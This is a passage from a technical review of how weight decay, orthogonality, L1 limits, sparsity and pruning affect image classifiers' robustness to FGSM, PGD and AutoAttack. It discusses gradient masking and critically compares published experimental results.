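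Masking can also have other sources. In *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers*, Shor, Fetaya and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that first fit a small neural network to each image and then classify that network's parameters. Without any robust training, these systems resisted white-box attacks better than ordinary classifiers. They attribute this to the fitting procedure, which obscures the gradients. The advantage was limited under attacks that use no gradients.

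The distinction between curvature and masking is not always sharp. Qin and colleagues count an extremely uneven loss as a form of masking, because it can keep a gradient attack from finding adversarial images within a few steps. In practice, curvature is the better explanation if a longer gradient attack finds the adversarial images that FGSM missed. If gradient attacks keep failing where other methods succeed, the gradients are masked.

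### Checks that separate the causes

| Check | If the loss is moderately curved | If gradients vanish |
|---|---|---|
| More steps and restarts | Accuracy falls, then levels off | Accuracy may stay high |
| A loss insensitive to logit scale | Accuracy changes little | Accuracy falls sharply |
| Gradient-free and transfer attacks | Usually weaker than long PGD | Can be stronger than PGD |
| Raising the budget | Accuracy reaches zero | Accuracy may stop falling too early |

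The easiest way to check whether an iterative attack has run long enough is to give it more steps. For a larger network fine-tuned with CURE, accuracy was 41.4% under 20 steps of PGD and 41.1% under both 40 and 100, so 20 steps had found nearly all the adversarial examples that PGD could find. Restarting from different random points helps when the loss surface is uneven. Neither check is sufficient, because recomputing a zero gradient still gives zero. Auto-PGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack, adjusts its step size to avoid the weakness of a fixed one. It starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget. When fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when progress has stopped, it halves the step size and continues from the image with the highest loss so far.

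To remove the effect of logit scale, Croce and Hein use the difference of logits ratio,

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by 10 multiplies the numerator and denominator equally and leaves the ratio unchanged. The Carlini–Wagner loss is not scale-invariant, but it contains no exponentials, so only extreme scaling affects it. Across 43 networks trained to resist $L_\infty$ attacks, the most effective version of ordinary PGD left an average accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy, 50.4% with the Carlini–Wagner loss and 50.5% with DLR.

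In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) keep cross-entropy but first rescale the logits so that the gap between the largest two always equals a chosen constant. They derive the constant that minimises the rounding error and report that the resulting attack is stronger than attacks with plain cross-entropy, the Carlini–Wagner loss or DLR on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

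Gradient-free attacks avoid the problem. They use less information than a good white-box attack, so they should normally do worse. The gradient-free attack SPSA did do worse against the CURE network, which kept 44.5% accuracy. One defence that Croce and Hein tested had 40.0% accuracy under cross-entropy PGD but 20.4% under Square Attack, which is a strong sign of masking. A small advantage for the gradient-free attack is weaker evidence of masking, because on MNIST, Square Attack was about two points stronger than PGD even against the adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues.

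A transfer attack uses adversarial images made for a different network. In a study of weight decay, the natural choice for that other network is a copy trained with a different decay coefficient. If a network trained without weight decay is fooled more often by images made for a strongly decayed copy than by images made from its own gradients, its gradients are masked.

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues proposed raising the attack budget until accuracy reaches zero. Galloway and colleagues used this test on CIFAR-10 with $L_\infty$ budgets up to 128 out of 255. At that maximum, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and the network must give them all the same label. If the test set has ten equally common classes, true robust accuracy is therefore at most 10%, and any higher measurement proves that the attack has failed.

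Carlini and colleagues published guidelines for evaluating defences in 2019. Croce and Hein call them seminal but found that even papers that tried to follow them could overestimate robustness. They recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence. Yu and colleagues describe AutoAttack as the de facto standard, though they cite evidence that it still overestimates the robustness of defences that combine several networks. In comparisons of weight penalties, the result of each AutoAttack component is worth reporting alongside the combined figure, because a large difference between the cross-entropy and DLR versions of PGD can reveal a problem with logit scale. In the most extreme case in Croce and Hein's tests, accuracy was 89.5% under the cross-entropy version and 0% under the DLR version.

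## Norm penalties under standard training: controlled comparisons

An experimenter can measure how a weight penalty affects robustness to both kinds of attack by training the same network several times, changing only the penalty, and attacking every copy with FGSM and PGD. Few published experiments do all of this. Liu and colleagues come closest. WEISSI, their alternative to weight decay, improved robustness to both attacks about equally on small MNIST networks, but on a deep residual network it improved robustness to FGSM and reduced robustness to PGD.

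### Weight decay, orthogonality and WEISSI

Liu and colleagues used ordinary weight decay with a coefficient of $10^{-4}$ as their main baseline. They compared it with WEISSI, which penalises the product of the layers' norms and adds a sparsity term, and with an orthogonality constraint that Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Parseval Networks*. After each training step, the constraint changes every hidden weight matrix by

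$$W\leftarrow(1+\beta)W-\beta WW^\top W .$$

The Parseval update replaces each singular value $\sigma$ with $\sigma+\beta\sigma(1-\sigma^2)$, so values above 1 shrink and values below 1 grow. Weight decay multiplies all the singular values by the same number, slightly less than 1. In a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, Cisse and colleagues found that the Parseval constraint kept the singular values tightly clustered around 1, while weight decay left many of them close to zero.

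The MNIST tests used a fully connected network with two hidden layers and a small convolutional network, each trained from five random starts. For CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues used VGG16, a plain convolutional network, and WRN-28-10, a wide residual network with 28 layers. They trained each three times and reported the run with the median test accuracy. They left out batch normalisation, a common step that rescales each layer's outputs, because it cancels the effect of shrinking the weights. PGD took ten steps. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.01 is about 2.6 on a 0–255 scale.

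| Network and budget | Penalty | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Attack gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 0.03 | Weight decay | 96.98 | 88.05 | 87.68 | 0.37 |
| | WEISSI | 97.66 | 90.22 | 90.09 | 0.13 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 0.03 | Weight decay | 98.73 | 92.28 | 92.22 | 0.06 |
| | WEISSI | 98.83 | 94.32 | 93.85 | 0.47 |
| VGG16, 0.01 | Weight decay | 90.72 | 47.36 | 27.67 | 19.69 |
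| | Orthogonality | 88.72 | 48.55 | 34.63 | 13.92 |
| | WEISSI | 91.06 | 47.52 | 28.57 | 18.95 |
| WRN-28-10, 0.01 | Weight decay | 92.22 | 47.18 | 21.25 | 25.93 |
| | Orthogonality | 92.86 | 45.25 | 12.78 | 32.47 |
| | Orthogonality, averaged blocks | 91.33 | 42.73 | 27.90 | 14.83 |
| | WEISSI | 92.45 | 50.34 | 16.71 | 33.63 |
| | WEISSI, averaged blocks | 89.06 | 53.17 | 30.87 | 22.30 |

On MNIST, WEISSI raised accuracy by about two percentage points under both attacks, which is more than the variation between random starts (a standard deviation of at most 0.7 points). But the attack budget was only 0.03, a tenth of the usual one for MNIST. With or without WEISSI, ten-step PGD found almost no adversarial examples that FGSM had missed, so we can't tell from these networks whether a gain against FGSM would hold against a much stronger attack.

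The effect of WEISSI differs far more between the two attacks on CIFAR-10. On VGG16, it raised accuracy by 0.2 points under FGSM and 0.9 under PGD, which could easily be chance with three runs. On WRN-28-10, it raised accuracy under FGSM from 47.18% to 50.34% but lowered accuracy under PGD from 21.25% to 16.71%. This would be expected if the penalty shrank the gradient at the original image but made it change direction faster within the perturbation budget. Liu and colleagues found fewer test images with input gradients of length 2 to 5 under WEISSI than under the other penalties, but they did not measure how fast the gradients changed direction.

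The ranking also changes with the budget. At 0.03, WEISSI did slightly better than weight decay on WRN-28-10 under PGD (3.03% against 2.03%) and much better under FGSM (28.50% against 20.04%). By contrast, orthogonality on VGG16 was seven points better than weight decay under PGD at 0.01 but nearly twelve points worse at 0.03, where its accuracy was 1.46%. A comparison at a single budget would therefore be a poor guide to which penalty makes a network more robust.

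Liu and colleagues also trained the residual network with only one of WEISSI's two terms. The product term alone helped against FGSM, and the sparsity term alone helped against PGD. They concluded that sparsity is crucial against PGD, while a smoother decision boundary helps against FGSM. This conclusion is doubtful because a smoother boundary should help at least as much against PGD, which, unlike FGSM, exploits changes in the gradient's direction. Plain WEISSI also did worse than weight decay under PGD at 0.01, even though it included the sparsity term at the same strength as the version with averaged blocks.

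### Averaging in the residual blocks

The averaged blocks in the table change the network as well as the penalty. In the variant, which Liu and colleagues call convex aggregation and took from Parseval networks, block $l$ computes a weighted average of its input and its layers' output instead of their sum:

$$h_l=\alpha_l h_{l-1}+\beta_l F_l(h_{l-1}),\qquad \alpha_l+\beta_l=1,$$

where $F_l$ stands for the block's layers. Training chooses $\alpha_l$ and $\beta_l$, neither of which can be negative.

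With two blocks, the gradient can take four routes back to the image: through the layers of both blocks, through those of only one (two routes), or around both. In an ordinary network, each route has weight 1, so if no route can stretch the gradient by more than a factor of $s$, the whole network can stretch it by at most $4s$. With averaging, the routes have weights $\alpha_1\alpha_2$, $\beta_1\alpha_2$, $\alpha_1\beta_2$ and $\beta_1\beta_2$, which add up to $(\alpha_1+\beta_1)(\alpha_2+\beta_2)=1$, so the bound is only $s$. The same argument works for any number of blocks.

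WEISSI with averaging had the highest accuracy on WRN-28-10 under both attacks (53.17% and 30.87%), but its clean accuracy was 3.4 points lower than plain WEISSI's. Most of the improvement against PGD probably comes from the averaging, which raised PGD accuracy by similar amounts with two quite different penalties, 14.2 points with WEISSI and 15.1 with orthogonality. Liu and colleagues did not include a network with weight decay and averaged blocks, which would have tested this directly.

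The coefficient of the product term also differed, from $10^{-24}$ in plain WEISSI to $10^{-30}$ with averaging. The coefficients are this small because the product of so many squared norms is very large. At a budget of 0.03, averaging raised accuracy under PGD from 3.03% to 12.40% for WEISSI, but only from 0.55% to 1.01% for orthogonality, so the penalty may matter more with averaging.

### The same networks after adversarial training

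WEISSI's opposite effects on the residual network disappeared when Liu and colleagues trained it on adversarial images with a budget of 0.01.

| Network and budget | Penalty | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Attack gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 0.03 | Weight decay | 97.44 | 94.09 | 93.92 | 0.17 |
| | WEISSI | 98.09 | 95.32 | 95.19 | 0.13 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 0.03 | Weight decay | 98.98 | 97.69 | 97.67 | 0.02 |
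| | WEISSI | 98.97 | 97.75 | 97.74 | 0.01 |
| VGG16, 0.01 | Weight decay | 87.64 | 69.18 | 65.11 | 4.07 |
| | Orthogonality | 84.61 | 66.93 | 64.06 | 2.87 |
| | WEISSI | 88.06 | 70.27 | 66.17 | 4.10 |
| WRN-28-10, 0.01 | Weight decay | 89.44 | 74.23 | 72.56 | 1.67 |
| | Orthogonality | 89.39 | 74.22 | 73.13 | 1.09 |
| | Orthogonality, averaged blocks | 83.82 | 65.67 | 64.44 | 1.23 |
| | WEISSI | 89.90 | 75.18 | 73.51 | 1.67 |
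| | WEISSI, averaged blocks | 87.69 | 72.33 | 70.19 | 2.14 |

On WRN-28-10, WEISSI was about one point more accurate than weight decay under each attack, so the gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy was the same for both penalties. At a budget of 0.03, WEISSI's gains grew to 4.0 points under FGSM and 3.1 under PGD. Averaging, which had helped a lot earlier, lowered WEISSI's accuracy under PGD by 3.3 points at 0.01 and raised it by 1.2 at 0.03.

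One likely reason is that adversarial training already makes the loss close to linear within a small perturbation budget, so the penalty has little effect on how the gradient's direction varies. Adversarial training also improved robustness far more than any change of penalty, raising the PGD accuracy of the residual network with weight decay from 21.25% to 72.56%.

### The original evidence for Parseval networks

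Cisse and colleagues tested Parseval networks only with FGSM, so their results cannot show a gap between single-step and iterative attacks. They argued that FGSM is a reasonable benchmark for attackers who do not know the network, because FGSM images transfer well between networks. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They measured attack size as a signal-to-noise ratio, $20\log_{10}(\lVert x\rVert_2/\lVert\delta\rVert_2)$. At a ratio of 40, the perturbation's $L_2$ norm is 1% of the image's, and at 33 it is 2.2%. For an image with a root mean square pixel value of 0.5, these correspond to $L_\infty$ budgets of about 0.005 and 0.011.

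At a ratio of 40, the full method (orthogonality and averaging) raised accuracy from 76.62% to 81.76% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.62% to 55.41% on CIFAR-100. The baselines used weight decay, batch normalisation and dropout. The gains were less consistent at a ratio of 33. Orthogonality without averaging lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 67.21% to 61.38%. When both CIFAR-100 networks had single-step adversarial training, the full method scored 39.56%, below the baseline's 51.78%. On SVHN, the differences at these two ratios were about one percentage point or less.

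In *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, Liang and Huang (2021) describe the improvement in these results as slight in most cases and negative in some. They also object that, in convolutional layers, the method constrains the norm of the reshaped filters rather than the norm of the convolution itself.

The comparison by Liu and colleagues is further evidence against a general benefit. In their residual networks with standard training, the full method was worse than weight decay under FGSM at all three budgets they tried. Under PGD, it was better at 0.01 but not at 0.03. They left out batch normalisation and used a weaker orthogonality update on CIFAR-10 ($\beta=0.0001$ instead of 0.0003), so this was not an exact replication. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still repeats the original claim that Parseval networks are more robust than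 their vanilla counterparts.

### L1, L2 and spectral constraints under longer attacks

In *Absum*, Kanai and colleagues (2019) compared L1 and L2 penalties, a spectral constraint that clips singular values above a threshold, and their own penalty, Absum, applying each only to the convolution filters. They attacked the networks using PGD with 40 steps on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 100 steps on the colour datasets. The table gives accuracy under PGD after standard training.

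| Dataset and budget | None | L2 | L1 | Spectral | Absum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.15 | 33.26 | 34.34 | 43.92 | 49.12 | 13.30 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.10 | 20.97 | 26.12 | 22.43 | 24.03 | 21.92 |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 0.17 | 8.42 | 5.61 | 13.39 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100, 4/255 | 2.02 | 4.61 | 4.26 | 7.03 | 2.85 |
| SVHN, 4/255 | 8.44 | 10.46 | 11.78 | 22.34 | 9.36 |

The L1, L2 and spectral penalties all beat no penalty in every row, so norm penalties can help against multi-step attacks. But the gains are small at the attack budgets that matter. The best result on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 1.87%, with L2. L1 beat L2 on MNIST and SVHN but not on the other three datasets, so the rule from linear classifiers that an L1 penalty suits $L_\infty$ attacks is not a reliable guide for these convolutional networks.

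Absum penalises the absolute value of the sum of a filter's weights. A filter with weights 5 and −5 has an Absum penalty of zero, but an L1 norm of 10. Kanai and colleagues designed Absum against an attack that adds a single-frequency wave pattern to the image. On CIFAR-10, the average accuracy under such patterns was 79.05% with Absum and 66.64% without a penalty. Under PGD, Absum made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 and was much worse than no penalty on MNIST. A large gain against one attack therefore may not carry over to another, even when neither is FGSM.

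After adversarial training, Absum had the highest accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.30 (90.78%), compared with 87.06% for L1, 85.96% for L2 and 84.86% for no penalty. The spectral constraint lowered accuracy to 76.92%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all five results were within 0.8 points of one another.

The comparison probably favours the penalties. For L1, L2 and Absum, Kanai and colleagues tried nine strengths, from $10^{-7}$ to 10, trained once at each strength and reported the best result. The best of nine runs will tend to look better than a single run without a penalty, even if the penalty has no effect. They also report PGD results without the chosen networks' clean accuracy, so readers cannot tell how much the penalties reduced it.

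A transfer attack showed no obvious sign of gradient masking in the best CIFAR-10 network. With the same spectral threshold, accuracy at 4/255 was 48.85% on PGD images transferred from another network and 13.39% under direct PGD.

### An L1 limit on each neuron

Fontana (2021), in *AND/OR Trade-off in Artificial Neurons*, constrained the L1 norm of each neuron's weights instead of penalising it. Fontana hypothesised that a neuron is easy to fool if many inputs each contribute a little to its activation, because an attacker can slightly change all of them. Before each training batch, the method rescales the neuron's positive weights to sum to 1 and, if necessary, shrinks its negative weights so that their absolute values sum to at most 1. Changing every input by $\varepsilon$ can then change the weighted sum by at most $2\varepsilon$.

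Perturbations can still grow through the network despite the limit, because each neuron passes its weighted sum through an S-shaped function with a slope of up to 2. A neuron's output can therefore change by up to $4\varepsilon$. Fontana trained a fully connected network of this kind on MNIST.

| Budget | Ordinary network, FGSM | L1-limited network, FGSM | L1-limited network, PGD | Attack gap (points) |
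|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.774 | 0.928 | 0.923 | 0.5 |
| 0.10 | 0.294 | 0.891 | 0.882 | 0.9 |
| 0.20 | 0.015 | 0.813 | 0.774 | 3.9 |
| 0.30 | 0.000 | 0.714 | 0.569 | 14.5 |

For the same network, the gap between the attacks is negligible at the smallest budget and large at the usual 0.30, which makes the nearly equal MNIST gains from WEISSI at 0.03 less reassuring.

The high accuracy cannot be attributed to the L1 limit alone, because Fontana combined it with a filter on the inputs, a training term that rewards correlated inputs, and a second term that pushes neurons towards outputs of 0 or 1. This second term can make gradients vanish, since an S-shaped function is nearly flat where its output is close to 0 or 1. Brendel and Bethge had already broken a defence based on such saturation by restoring its gradients.

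Fontana argues that the L1 limit avoids the problem by making saturation harder to reach. PGD beat FGSM at every budget, so the gradients were of some use to the attacker. But 56.9% at a budget of 0.30 is implausibly good for a network with no adversarial training, and Fontana didn't check it with a gradient-free attack. Fontana also attacked the ordinary network only with FGSM, so the results don't show how much the method helped against PGD.

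### Stronger attacks and matched accuracy

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) restates the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues, which call for several kinds of attack, adapted to the defence and run until they converge. Liu and colleagues used FGSM and ten-step PGD, and some of their results suggest that ten steps were too few or that the gradients were poor. After standard training, their VGG16 networks with weight decay and WEISSI kept 13.13% and 16.23% accuracy, respectively, under PGD at a budget of 0.03. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured only 0.5% for a standard ResNet-18 under seven steps at about half that budget.

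A further experiment looks even less reliable. Liu and colleagues replaced the usual loss with the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss, which pulls each image's internal representation towards a fixed point for its class. Without adversarial training, the residual network with weight decay had 63.02% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.01 and 60.51% at 0.03. Tripling the budget lowered its accuracy by only 2.5 points but lowered the adversarially trained network's by more than 30, which suggests that the first network's gradients were masked. WEISSI's results were within 0.7 points of those for weight decay, so the comparison provides little evidence about the penalties.

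AutoAttack can change such figures considerably. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack for an adversarially trained WRN-28-10 at 8/255. Comparisons between networks may change less than the figures themselves. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack led to the same conclusions as a combination of FGSM and PGD for nearly all the training methods and architectures it compared. In two cases, FGSM and PGD showed an improvement that AutoAttack did not, though the differences were not statistically significant. The four-point effect of WEISSI on the residual network could be real, but it is small enough that a stronger attack could change it.

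Liang and Huang used AutoAttack to compare penalties. They trained four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, with clipped singular values, and with norm decay, their own method, which penalises the largest row or column sum of absolute weights. Every network had almost no robust accuracy at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, so they reduced the budget to 1/255. The table gives robust accuracy for some of the settings, with clean accuracy in brackets.

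| Network | No penalty | Weight decay $10^{-4}$ | Weight decay $10^{-2}$ | Clipped at 1.5 | Clipped at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2 (90.4) | 60.6 (90.1) | 56.3 (91.6) | 54.1 (90.0) | 48.8 (87.6) |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0 (93.2) | 33.9 (93.1) | 28.2 (94.3) | 43.2 (94.2) | 35.2 (93.6) |
| SENet-18 | 35.7 (93.1) | 37.0 (93.0) | 23.5 (94.2) | 35.2 (93.8) | 30.5 (93.8) |
| RegNetX-200MF | 34.8 (91.8) | 30.0 (92.3) | 23.7 (93.6) | 29.0 (93.0) | 27.7 (93.9) |

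Strong weight decay made all four networks more accurate on clean images but less robust, and the strongest setting of every method lowered robust accuracy in all four. Vanishing gradients in the unpenalised networks are unlikely to explain these losses, because the attack was AutoAttack. Milder settings had mixed effects. Clipping at 1.5 raised the ResNet's robust accuracy by 6.2 points and its clean accuracy by 1.0, but all sixteen penalised versions of RegNet were less robust than the unpenalised one.

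Liang and Huang suggest that a network with small norms may have to give up flatness around the images to stay accurate. For example, no function with a slope of at most 1 can closely fit $1/x$ between 0.5 and 1, where the slope reaches 4. They also found that the layers of adversarially trained networks had norms at least as large as those of ordinary networks. Neither point shows that small norms cause fragility. ResNets normally include batch normalisation, so a layer's norm is a poor measure of the network's sensitivity.

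These results conflict with those of Kanai and colleagues, whose ResNet-18 with an L2 coefficient of $10^{-2}$ kept 8.42% accuracy under PGD at 4/255. The stronger attack or the difference in training may explain the conflict. Kanai and colleagues trained for 350 epochs with an initial learning rate of 0.1, while Liang and Huang trained for 120 epochs with an initial rate of 0.01, so the same coefficient may produce weights of different sizes.

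Clean accuracy complicates all of these comparisons, because the penalty changes it and that can change robust accuracy too. In the linear models of Szegedy and colleagues, stronger decay lowered clean accuracy and raised robustness, but in Liang and Huang's networks it did the reverse. A fairer test would tune each penalty so that all the networks have the same clean accuracy, and then compare them at several budgets.

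A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that changes only the weight penalty and tests the networks with AutoAttack. The closest is *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025), which compares two small fully connected networks trained to about 45% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. One used weight decay and the other used a spectral cap, which reduces large singular values and leaves small ones nearly unchanged. The product bound on the Lipschitz constant was 7,618.8 with weight decay and 15.2 with the cap. The capped network lost accuracy more slowly as the budget of an $L_2$ attack on 2,000 test images grew. But it also used a different optimiser, Muon instead of AdamW, so the cap may not be the only cause.

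## Sparsity and low rank: experiments that disagree

Liu and colleagues concluded that sparsity is crucial against PGD. Other researchers have tested sparsity more directly, by deleting weights or penalising them until many reach zero, and their results conflict. Removing individual weights has usually made networks more robust, up to a limit, but concentrating a layer's weight in a few rows or singular values has usually reduced robustness. The experiments also differ in whether the weights could shrink too, which may matter just as much.

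### Pruning single weights

Guo and colleagues repeated their pruning test of linear classifiers on four deep networks. LeNet-300-100, which has two fully connected hidden layers, and the convolutional LeNet-5 classified MNIST digits. A 14-layer VGG-like network and the residual network ResNet-32 classified CIFAR-10 photographs. Guo and colleagues trained ten copies of each network, then alternated pruning and retraining as before. They left the first and last layers of the CIFAR-10 networks dense to protect clean accuracy.

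As more weights were pruned, all four networks first became more robust to both $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ attacks, then less robust. The linear classifiers had become more robust only to $L_\infty$ attacks. Robustness, especially to $L_2$ attacks, sometimes fell sharply before clean accuracy did, so an engineer who monitors only clean accuracy may prune too far.

A second experiment produced the same rise and fall with an L1 penalty on the outputs of the hidden units instead of on the weights. The penalty switches off more units for each image. The first row for each network is the version without the penalty.

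| Network | Inactive units | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Mean DeepFool distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 45.3% | 98.20% | 28.6% | 1.32 |
| | 75.9% | 98.27% | 39.9% | 1.59 |
| | 95.2% | 97.96% | 21.0% | 1.14 |
| LeNet-5 | 51.3% | 99.11% | 73.9% | 2.78 |
| | 97.5% | 99.19% | 77.3% | 3.17 |
| | 99.6% | 99.10% | 67.4% | 2.08 |

The sparsest LeNet-5 has almost the same clean accuracy as the unpenalised one, but its accuracy under FGSM is 6.5 points lower, and DeepFool can fool it with a perturbation only three quarters as large.

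Guo and colleagues also attacked two heavily pruned networks from an earlier project. A LeNet-300-100 with 98.2% of its weights removed was more accurate under FGSM than its dense original (38.2% against 26.6%) but less robust to DeepFool, with an average DeepFool distance of 1.106 against 1.390. A LeNet-5 with 99.1% of its weights removed did worse than its dense original under both attacks.

The LeNet-300-100 results don't establish whether the number of steps explains why the gain against a single-step attack disappeared against an iterative one, because the attacks also used different norms. All the single-step attacks had an $L_\infty$ budget, and all the iterative ones minimised the $L_2$ size of the change. In the linear classifiers, where extra steps make little or no difference, the change of norm alone was enough to produce different results.

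Average distance is only a rough guide to robust accuracy, so the two measures can also give conflicting results on their own. Running PGD with the same $L_\infty$ budget as FGSM would have avoided both problems.

The ResNet-32 results also need some caution. Guo and colleagues note that these networks resisted some DeepFool examples, and that iterations after the first made little sense in those cases. This may mean the attack was following poor gradients.

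### Sparse and low-rank weights together

Langenberg, Balda and colleagues argue in *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) that low rank should help as well. They start with a linear classifier that has weights on directions in which the images never vary. For example, the corner pixels of MNIST digits are always black, so weights on them don't affect the output for clean images, but an attacker can change the output by brightening those pixels. Projecting the weights onto the directions in which images do vary leaves every clean prediction unchanged. It also makes the classifier at least as robust to $L_\infty$ attacks, provided the projection does not make the weights denser. A low-rank first layer might have a similar effect in a deep network.

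Langenberg and colleagues measure sparsity and rank with two ratios,

$$\bar s(W)=\frac{\lVert W\rVert_1}{\lVert W\rVert_F},\qquad \bar r(W)=\frac{\lVert W\rVert_*}{\lVert W\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert W\rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm. Lower values mean sparser weights and lower rank, and neither ratio changes if all the weights shrink together. The first is WEISSI's sparsity term for one layer. The second is 10 for layer A in the table of penalties and 1 for layer B, although B is the denser of the two.

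The experiments used two small networks, a fully connected one on MNIST and a convolutional one on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. At an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.05, the attacks fooled the unpenalised networks on nearly all the images those networks had classified correctly. L1 and nuclear-norm penalties on the early layers made the networks substantially harder to fool, and in the convolutional network a stronger nuclear-norm penalty helped more. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell only from 95.1% with neither penalty to 94.5% with both. On Fashion-MNIST, it fell from 90.4% to 89.2% with L1 alone and to 84.0% with the strongest nuclear-norm penalty. The adversarially trained network had a clean accuracy of 86.4% and was more robust.

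These results held under FGSM and 20 steps of PGD, but the budget was so small that the two attacks often produced similar images. The penalties made the weights both smaller and sparser, so either change could have produced the gain.

Langenberg and colleagues found that adversarial training made the weights sparser and lower in rank even without a penalty. The change was clearest in the first layer of the MNIST network, where the weights looked like random noise after standard training but had strong repeated patterns after adversarial training. In the second layer of the convolutional network, PGD training lowered the rank more than FGSM training did.

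This doesn't establish that sparsity makes networks robust. Adversarial training could cause both the sparsity and the robustness, as it does in a linear classifier, where the loss under an $L_\infty$ attack contains the $L_1$ norm of the weights. Langenberg and colleagues conclude that sparsity and low rank do not fully explain why adversarial training works.

In *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) fixed the first layer of each classifier before training the rest. For that layer they used either principal component analysis (PCA), in which each output can depend on every pixel, or sparse PCA, in which each output depends on only a few. On MNIST and a two-class task from CIFAR-10, the sparse version lost accuracy more slowly as attacks grew stronger.

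Steunou and colleagues attribute this to smaller norms, which can be only part of the explanation. In their formulation, the rows of the matrix have length 1 in both PCA and sparse PCA. The rows in PCA are also perpendicular, which gives the matrix a spectral norm of 1, the smallest possible for rows of that length. So sparse PCA cannot lower the spectral norm, but it can lower the sum of the column lengths by ignoring some pixels, and that sum limits the effect of an $L_\infty$ attack. The argument therefore supports sparsity against $L_\infty$ attacks much better than against $L_2$ attacks.

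### A gain of 34 points under PGD

Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026) report the largest benefit, in *Domain-Aware Pruning*. They froze the weights of a ResNet-50 trained on PACS, a set of images in four visual styles. They then learned which individual weights to delete, favouring the deletion of those whose gradients pointed in opposite directions for different styles. The table compares the original network with the version that kept 20% of its weights, on images in the styles seen during training. Both had a clean accuracy of 96%.

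| $L_\infty$ budget (out of 255) | FGSM, dense | FGSM, sparse | PGD, dense | PGD, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91.7% | 94.5% | 81.0% | 91.4% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 92.5% | 65.0% | 85.0% |
| 2 | 80.5% | 88.4% | 35.5% | 69.3% |
| 4 | 72.5% | 81.6% | 15.7% | 40.7% |
| 8 | 65.1% | 71.5% | 5.7% | 12.4% |

At a budget of 2, sparsity added 7.9 points of accuracy under FGSM and 33.8 under PGD, and the gap between the attacks shrank from 45.0 points to 19.1. Most of the difference in gains arose because FGSM did so little damage to the dense network that there was little to recover. The larger gain under PGD therefore does not necessarily mean that sparsity is especially good against iterative attacks. FGSM lowered the dense network's accuracy by 15.5 points and the sparse network's by 7.8, while PGD lowered them by 60.5 and 26.9, so pruning removed about half of the damage from each attack. On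 a second dataset, OfficeHome, it removed about a third in each case.

In the PGD columns, the sparse network also did about as well as the dense one did at half the budget. Because accuracy falls steeply between budgets of 1 and 4, this meant a large gain in accuracy there. The gain was only 6.8 points at a budget of 8, and it vanished for a style that the network had not seen in training.

Gradient masking could explain the result only if it affected the sparse network more. If the dense network had very large logits, vanishing gradients would have hidden some of its weakness and made the sparse network's gain look too small. The sparse network's gradients were of some use to the attacks, since PGD beat FGSM at every budget and reduced the network's accuracy to 12.4%.

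The attack settings are a bigger concern. PGD took five steps at the two smallest budgets and ten at the others, and each step was half the budget. Steps that long can jump back and forth across an adversarial region without landing in it, which would most overstate the robustness of a network whose adversarial regions are small. Sazdar and colleagues report no other attacks. Croce and Hein found networks whose accuracy fell by more than 30 points when they improved the attack, so a test with AutoAttack could change the gain considerably.

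It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from sparsity itself, because learning which weights to keep is a form of training. In *S2AP*, Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took a ResNet-18 with random weights and, without training those weights, used adversarial images to learn which 90% to delete. The resulting network classified 34.4% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack at a budget of 8. Sazdar and colleagues did not use adversarial images, but their sparse network still had extra optimisation that the dense one lacked. A dense network with the same extra training would have been a better baseline.

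Sazdar and colleagues suggest that the deleted weights were sensitive to small input changes as well as to changes of style, so deleting them smoothed the loss. They acknowledge that these are different kinds of sensitivity, and they did not measure how quickly the input gradient changed direction. Another possible reason is that the surviving weights kept their values, so every pruned layer had a smaller total norm.

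### Fewer rows and lower rank at a fixed scale

Theorems by Barsbey and colleagues predict that a network with a fixed total weight norm becomes more fragile when a few rows or singular values carry most of that norm. To test this, they first trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 units on MNIST, using a nuclear-norm penalty. After every step they rescaled the weight matrix to the same Frobenius norm, so the penalty could only change how that norm was distributed.

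As the penalty grew, the layer could be compressed more, but its accuracy under attack fell sharply. The adversarial perturbations aligned with the matrix's leading singular directions and shifted the hidden layer's outputs further relative to their length. In a similar CIFAR-10 network, PGD converged on one of these directions within six iterations. An attack that estimates gradients from the logits alone also found them, but took about 200 steps.

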